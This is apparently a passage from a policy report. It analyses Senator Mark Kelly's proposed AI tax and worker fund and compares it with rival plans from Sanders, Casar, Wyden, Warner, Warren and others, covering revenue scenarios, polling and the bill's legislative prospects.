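Several leaders of AI companies have said they would accept higher taxes. Amodei proposed his 3 percent tax on AI revenue in May 2025. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called progressive taxation a natural response to extreme inequality and wrote that it could be general or target AI companies. He also warned other wealthy people that they would get a badly designed tax if they did not support a well-designed one.

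OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, took a broader approach. It suggested shifting taxes from labor toward capital, including higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthy. It also raised the possibility of taxing automated labor, and proposed a public wealth fund and a safety net that would expand automatically when measures of displacement worsened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Vinod Khosla have called for drastic tax cuts for workers.

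These positions are less costly to the companies than they may seem. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money, a higher tax on profits would fall on competitors such as Google and suppliers such as Nvidia instead. Amodei's tax on revenue is a more serious offer, because Anthropic would owe it immediately. Both companies also have an interest in looking responsible while Congress decides how to regulate them.

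Amodei's essay and OpenAI's paper came out months before Kelly introduced his bill, so neither is a response to it. Roll Call's report on the introduction includes no comment from an AI company. Shirley's endorsement doesn't indicate Microsoft's current position, since he stepped down as its president in 1990. The companies' general statements suggest that Anthropic would object less to a tax on AI use than Google or Meta would to a tax on advertising, but their reactions would depend more on the tax rates than on the principle of being taxed.

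### Should the money go into a dedicated fund?

A dedicated fund could protect support for workers when priorities in Congress change. Kelly's roadmap says Trade Adjustment Assistance was often underfunded. It therefore calls for mandatory spending, which continues from year to year without a new vote, and for a structure insulated from "short-term political or business pressures". A college is more likely to hire instructors for a two-year nursing course if it can count on funding for the second year.

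A fund may also make a tax more acceptable to voters who doubt that Congress will spend new money well, by letting them see where the revenue goes. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue from any AI tax to go directly to ordinary people rather than into the government's general budget, according to PYMNTS.

But workers mainly need mandatory spending, which does not require a dedicated tax. General revenue pays for the earned income tax credit, which goes to millions of low-wage families every year under permanent law. Congress could guarantee higher unemployment benefits in the same way, so that the money would not depend on Google's ad sales or Nvidia's earnings.

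Reason Foundation mentions the Universal Service Fund as a precedent for Kelly's plan. Telephone companies pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the fund, usually by adding a charge to customers' phone bills. The money subsidizes phone and internet service in rural and poor areas, schools and libraries. The programs survived, and Kelly wants that kind of reliability. But as customers moved to services outside the tax base, regulators had to raise the rate from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025. The tax base for Kelly's plan could also shrink, because AI products change faster than telephone calls do.

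A dedicated fund may also increase total spending on workers by less than the revenue it raises, because lawmakers can cut other spending on the same purpose. Several American states promised their lottery profits to schools, but William Evans and Ping Zhang (2007) found that only part of each dollar became additional spending on education. Congress could similarly cut existing job training programs once the AI Horizon Fund was paying for similar courses. Kelly could reduce this risk by requiring Congress or the states to maintain their current spending, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement.

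The greatest loss would be flexibility. Anyone designing a fund in 2026 has to guess what AI will do to workers. If AI mostly lowers wages without causing unemployment, higher unemployment benefits will help few of the people who need support. If AI has little effect on jobs, the companies will keep paying for a problem that did not appear, while the colleges, unions and nonprofits that receive grants lobby to keep them. Robb was troubled that the 2025 roadmap left open who would make the spending decisions and how the government would choose them. The bill's council only partly resolves his concern while its powers are unclear.

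Kelly's defenders can reply that flexibility has often been an excuse to do nothing. Congress was free to decide how much to help workers displaced by imports, and it provided too little. Congress could also write some flexibility into the law, for instance by letting spending rise and fall with unemployment in exposed occupations and by ending the taxes after ten years unless lawmakers renewed them. An expiration date would bring back some of the uncertainty the fund is supposed to remove, but ten years is long enough to train a nurse or an electrician.

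The case for a dedicated fund is therefore stronger for training and service job grants than for unemployment benefits. Unemployment benefits need the most money in recessions, when the technology taxes would probably bring in less, so general revenue suits them better. The grants can grow or shrink with the tax revenue, and the colleges and employers that run the programs would benefit from several years of predictable support.

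## How does the bill compare with rival plans, and could it pass?

In 2026, other members of Congress proposed taxing AI companies' shares, their sales and the data centers they depend on. One bipartisan House bill would give employers a credit for training their staff and would impose no new tax.

| Plan | What it taxes | Who pays | Where the money goes | Control over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
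| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Digital ad revenue, AI usage and excess profits | The largest technology companies | Unemployment benefits, service jobs, training and small businesses | None, since the council oversees only the fund |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Half of each company's equity, paid in new shares | AI businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing | Half the votes, plus board seats |
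| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | Large AI companies and some employers that run open-weight models | Public jobs | None |
| Wyden, draft | Data center receipts, with fewer tax breaks | Data center operators and some of their customers | Mainly people AI harms | None |
| Warner, S. 5054 | No new tax, but slower deductions | Companies that own AI data centers | General revenue | None |
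| Warren, outline | Data centers' energy use | Data center operators | Health care, jobs and education | None |
| Gottheimer and Lawler, H.R. 7576 | Nothing | Taxpayers in general | Employers that train workers in AI | None |

Some tax bills aimed at the same companies have other purposes. Congressman Jake Auchincloss's 50 percent tax on large sellers of digital ads, for example, would mostly pay for schools and local news.

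### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their income. His bill would make each company issue the Treasury enough new shares to give the government 50 percent of the company's equity. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. Its total value would stay the same, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it. If it later gave employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the Treasury another 10 million.

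The bill's tax covers AI data centers, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Nvidia and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would almost certainly owe it, so it is much broader than the tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

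A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes, because the Treasury would receive half of every class of shares. According to Mollenkamp, Sanders told reporters that the commission could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

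This is far more control than Kelly's bill would give the government. It also carries a risk that Kelly's bill does not, because a president who gained influence over the commission would have a say in every major American AI company. The rival bill lets the president remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits at some agencies.

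The fund could pay out 5 percent of its market value each year. Sanders estimated that payments would start at about $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion a year. To pay that much, the fund would need shares worth $6.8 trillion, and the companies would have to be worth twice that. Those values are plausible only because the bill covers chipmakers and cloud businesses.

Finding the cash would be harder. Sanders said the money would come from dividends because the fund could not sell its shares, but he acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. Even if Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had paid out all $492 billion of their 2025 profits as dividends, the government's half would have come to about $720 per person.

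### Casar's tax and jobs program

Representative Greg Casar's plan is closer to Kelly's because it would also put tax revenue into a trust fund for workers. Gene Sperling and Randi Weingarten, who endorsed Kelly's bill, had earlier joined the press call for Casar's bill, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

Each company would pay the larger of two amounts. When unemployment is low, these would be 2 percent of the market value of its tokens and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some sales to related companies. In an interview for The New York Times' *The A.I. Token Tax*, Casar said that using both measures would stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token.

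The tax on "discrete units of data" described in Thomson Reuters is a rate applied to the tokens' value, though the description could suggest a fixed charge per token. The tax would therefore fall when token prices fell, while Kelly's charge per 10 kilobytes would stay the same.

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services but processes tokens worth $18 billion, because many of its users pay nothing. The tax would be $360 million on its tokens or $300 million on its revenue, and the company would pay the larger amount. This assumes that free use counts, as *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, suggests. Casar's release refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If only those count, the tax on revenue would nearly always be larger.

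The rates would rise with a measure of unemployment called U-4 once it passed 5 percent. U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them.

Casar's bill also covers open-weight models, which Kelly's usage tax could easily miss. A company that ran such a model to reduce its workforce costs would owe the tax itself. But the Internal Revenue Service would have to judge why the company adopted the model, which is about as hard as proving that AI caused a layoff.

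The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that hired millions of unemployed Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits for full-time jobs in fields such as child care and housing. According to PRIA, the jobs would have to include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar told The New York Times that relying on training alone in a time of mass unemployment would be "like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", but up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

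His criticism is fair if AI leaves too few jobs for everyone, because trained workers would then compete for the same openings. Kelly's mix of benefits and training makes more sense if most displaced workers can find other jobs. Casar's subsidized jobs might not last beyond the subsidy, like those in earlier trials. His bill gives priority to permanent jobs to avoid this, but many of those would need grants every year.

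### Taxes on data centers and a credit for training

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* gives the rate only as "low single digits". Wyden would also deny new data centers several tax breaks, including the immediate deduction for equipment. His plan was still a white paper in August, when he asked for comments on how to spend the money and promised a fuller draft in the fall. He said helping people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority.

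A plan from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would end the immediate deduction for data centers that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, with an exception for buildings that meet a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. It would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, because companies would still take the deductions, only later. The revenue could therefore help start a fund but not support a permanent benefit.

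Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. According to the Miami Herald, she argues that the centers are built on American land and use a shared electric grid. Kelly made much the same argument in his 2025 roadmap. Warren would also raise other taxes, including one on wealth, and spend the money much more widely than Kelly would.

The bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per worker each year. An employer would reach the limit after spending about $8,300 on one worker.

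The credit may be worth much less than it seems. According to PRIA's *AI Workforce Training Act*, employers could not claim other credits or deductions for the same expenses. If that rules out the ordinary deduction for business costs, a profitable company that spent $1,000 would gain a $300 credit but lose a deduction worth $210, leaving it only $90 better off. The credit would also go to employers for training their own staff, so it would not help people who had already lost their jobs.

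### What the plans would collect in two cases

The Kelly, Casar and Sanders plans would perform very differently depending on whether profits or layoffs came first. Suppose that in both cases American customers buy $300 billion of AI services a year and all three plans cover the same AI companies.

In the first case, few people lose their jobs, and the companies' AI businesses earn $200 billion, of which $150 billion is above a normal return. They pay a quarter of their profit as dividends. In the second case, employers lay off many workers and U-4 unemployment reaches 10 percent. The AI businesses are still spending everything they take in, so they make no profit and pay no dividends.

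For Kelly's plan, the table uses the earlier middle case for the advertising and usage taxes, which together raise $12 billion, and a 30 percent excess profits tax. It assumes that Casar's 3 percent rate on revenue doubles at 10 percent unemployment. Casar's bill has a formula for the increase, but press accounts do not give it.

| Plan | Firms prosper, few layoffs | Layoffs come before profits |
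|---|---|---|
| Kelly | $57 billion | $12 billion |
| Casar | $9 billion | $18 billion |
| Sanders, from dividends | $25 billion | $0 |

Kelly's plan would raise the most in the first case, when workers would need the least help. Existing taxes would also bring in more. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue by 2030. That is almost four times what Kelly's taxes would collect in this case, though the gain could be smaller if more of the growth went to owners of capital.

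In the second case, Kelly's fund would collect $12 billion in a year when its programs might cost $77 billion or more. The $30 billion seed appropriation would cover less than half of the shortfall. Kelly could copy Casar's rule and raise his tax rates as unemployment rises, but doubling both the advertising and usage rates would still bring in only $24 billion.

Casar's tax would raise more money when workers needed it, but not nearly enough. If each job cost $75,000 a year with benefits and overhead, $18 billion would pay for 240,000 jobs. An increase in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put about 8.5 million more people out of work, so the program could hire fewer than 3 percent of them. Casar's rate would have to exceed 200 percent of AI revenue to hire them all.

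Sanders's fund would have no cash in the second case, though it would still own half of companies that might be very profitable later. Its directors could stop an AI company from selling a product they thought would destroy jobs, but they would have no seats on the boards of the banks and insurers making most of the layoffs.

A tax on data center receipts would be steadier than any of these, since cloud companies charge AI developers for computing whether or not the developers make money. But none of the plans would raise enough in the second case to support millions of unemployed people. Congress would probably have to borrow, as it did in 2009 and 2020.

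### Polls on AI taxes and job fears

Voters seem to like the idea of taxing AI companies. Ramzanali cites two polls that found 64 and 69 percent support, but neither tested support for Kelly's bill. Project 270 published the October poll, which the Democratic firm Impact Research worked on. Working Families Power, which is allied with the progressive Working Families Party, published the June poll. Its question was about taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers.

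The June wording makes the tax sound especially attractive because it names a company that has done something unpopular and a sympathetic group that would get the money. Neither summary mentions higher prices or slower growth, and support for a tax usually falls when a question includes such drawbacks.

Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In an August 2026 Gallup survey, 27 percent worried that technology could make their job obsolete in the near future, according to Roll Call. Younger workers worried most. The overall figure has risen modestly from 22 percent in 2023. The question covers all technology, not just AI.

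Many people who support taxing AI companies must therefore have other reasons, such as concern for their children or dislike of large technology companies. That support could help a candidate, but it might not last through a long industry campaign against a particular bill.

### What happens in January

Kelly introduced his bill without cosponsors, and later press accounts do not report any. Sanders's bill still had none after three months. Casar introduced his with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and Representative Ro Khanna joined them two weeks later. Kelly's bill and its rivals will lapse on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can revise and reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over.

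When Kelly published his roadmap in 2025, Axios judged his plans unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. Energy Central's *Sen. Mark Kelly's AI plan calls on tech firms to pay up* reprinted that assessment. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

Under Democratic control, committees could hold hearings on Kelly's bill, ask for official revenue estimates and send it to the floor. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so Kelly would need a House member to introduce a matching bill, or the Senate would have to add his taxes to a revenue bill that the House had already passed. Casar's bill is already in the House, where it went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law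 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

The Senate Finance Committee handles taxes and unemployment insurance, so it would control the two largest parts of Kelly's bill. Wyden would normally become its chair in January, and Sanders, Warner and Warren were also members in the current Congress, but Kelly was not. So the senators with the most influence over his bill would have their own AI tax plans, and Wyden also has a competing bill on unemployment benefits. Kelly's best chance may be to get parts of his plan into a larger Wyden bill.

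### How the taxes could avoid a filibuster

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end a *filibuster*, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. *Budget reconciliation* is a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority. It works in several steps:

1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees how much to change taxes or spending.
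2. The committees write the changes, and the budget committees usually combine them into one bill.
3. The Senate debates the bill for no more than 20 hours, which prevents a filibuster, and then votes on amendments.
4. Both houses pass the same text and send it to the president.

The Byrd rule keeps policies unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. If a senator objects to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally, keeping it takes 60 votes. Most of Kelly's taxes and benefits would comply with the rule. Congress used reconciliation in 2021 to extend extra unemployment payments, for example. His oversight council might not comply, because creating it would have little effect on the budget.

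The rule would be a much bigger obstacle for Sanders's bill. The Treasury could perhaps collect shares as a tax, but the board seats and the forced separation of AI businesses look like regulation. Without those provisions, the plan would lose most of the control over AI that Sanders wants. Gottheimer and Lawler's credit would easily comply with the rule.

Another part of the Byrd rule could force Kelly to change his plan. A reconciliation bill generally can't increase the deficit after the years it covers, usually ten. In the middle case above, Kelly's taxes would raise $23 billion a year and his programs would cost at least $37 billion, so he would have to raise the taxes, reduce the benefit or let it expire. Warner's plan could have a similar problem because it would lose money in later years, but the rule lets other provisions in the same part of the bill make up the difference.

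### Trump's signature and Kelly's own ambitions

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. President Trump will be in office until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Congress has very rarely enacted a major tax law over a veto. It did so in 1944, when President Roosevelt objected that the bill raised too little money, and in 1948, when President Truman objected to a tax cut. Neither law imposed a tax increase on a president who opposed raising taxes.

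Republican support for an AI tax is limited. In June 2026, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development and push it to other countries. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad", but that comment did not commit him to voting for three new taxes.

Trump has shown more interest in having the government own part of the companies. In June, he told reporters he planned to discuss federal stakes with the companies, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". His administration had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A small stake without control is very different from Sanders's plan, but Trump may be more willing to agree to a deal on shares than to one on taxing ads and profits.

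Kelly's bill is therefore very unlikely to become law in its present form before 2029. A sudden rise in unemployment could change that, since in March 2020 Republicans and Democrats agreed within weeks to large increases in benefits. But Congress borrowed to pay for those increases, and it could do so again instead of adopting Kelly's taxes.

Smaller measures have better prospects. Osmonbekov describes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators that would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. Kelly also has two Republican partners on his own AI DATA Act. Congress could pass either bill, or the training credit, without settling who should pay to support displaced workers.

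Roll Call describes Kelly as a "much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful", and his Senate seat is also up for election that year. The bill gives him a detailed position on AI and jobs whether or not it passes. It falls between Sanders's plan for public ownership and the more cautious proposals to trim tax breaks. That middle position could help him in both a Democratic primary and a general election.

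Kelly's presidential ambitions could make it harder to find cosponsors, because other possible candidates have little reason to help a rival's signature bill. Khanna, whom commentators also mention as a 2028 candidate, has already signed on to Casar's bill. But if a Democrat won the presidency that year and the party kept both houses, reconciliation would give AI taxes their first realistic path into law, and Kelly, if he were president, could make his plan the starting point.
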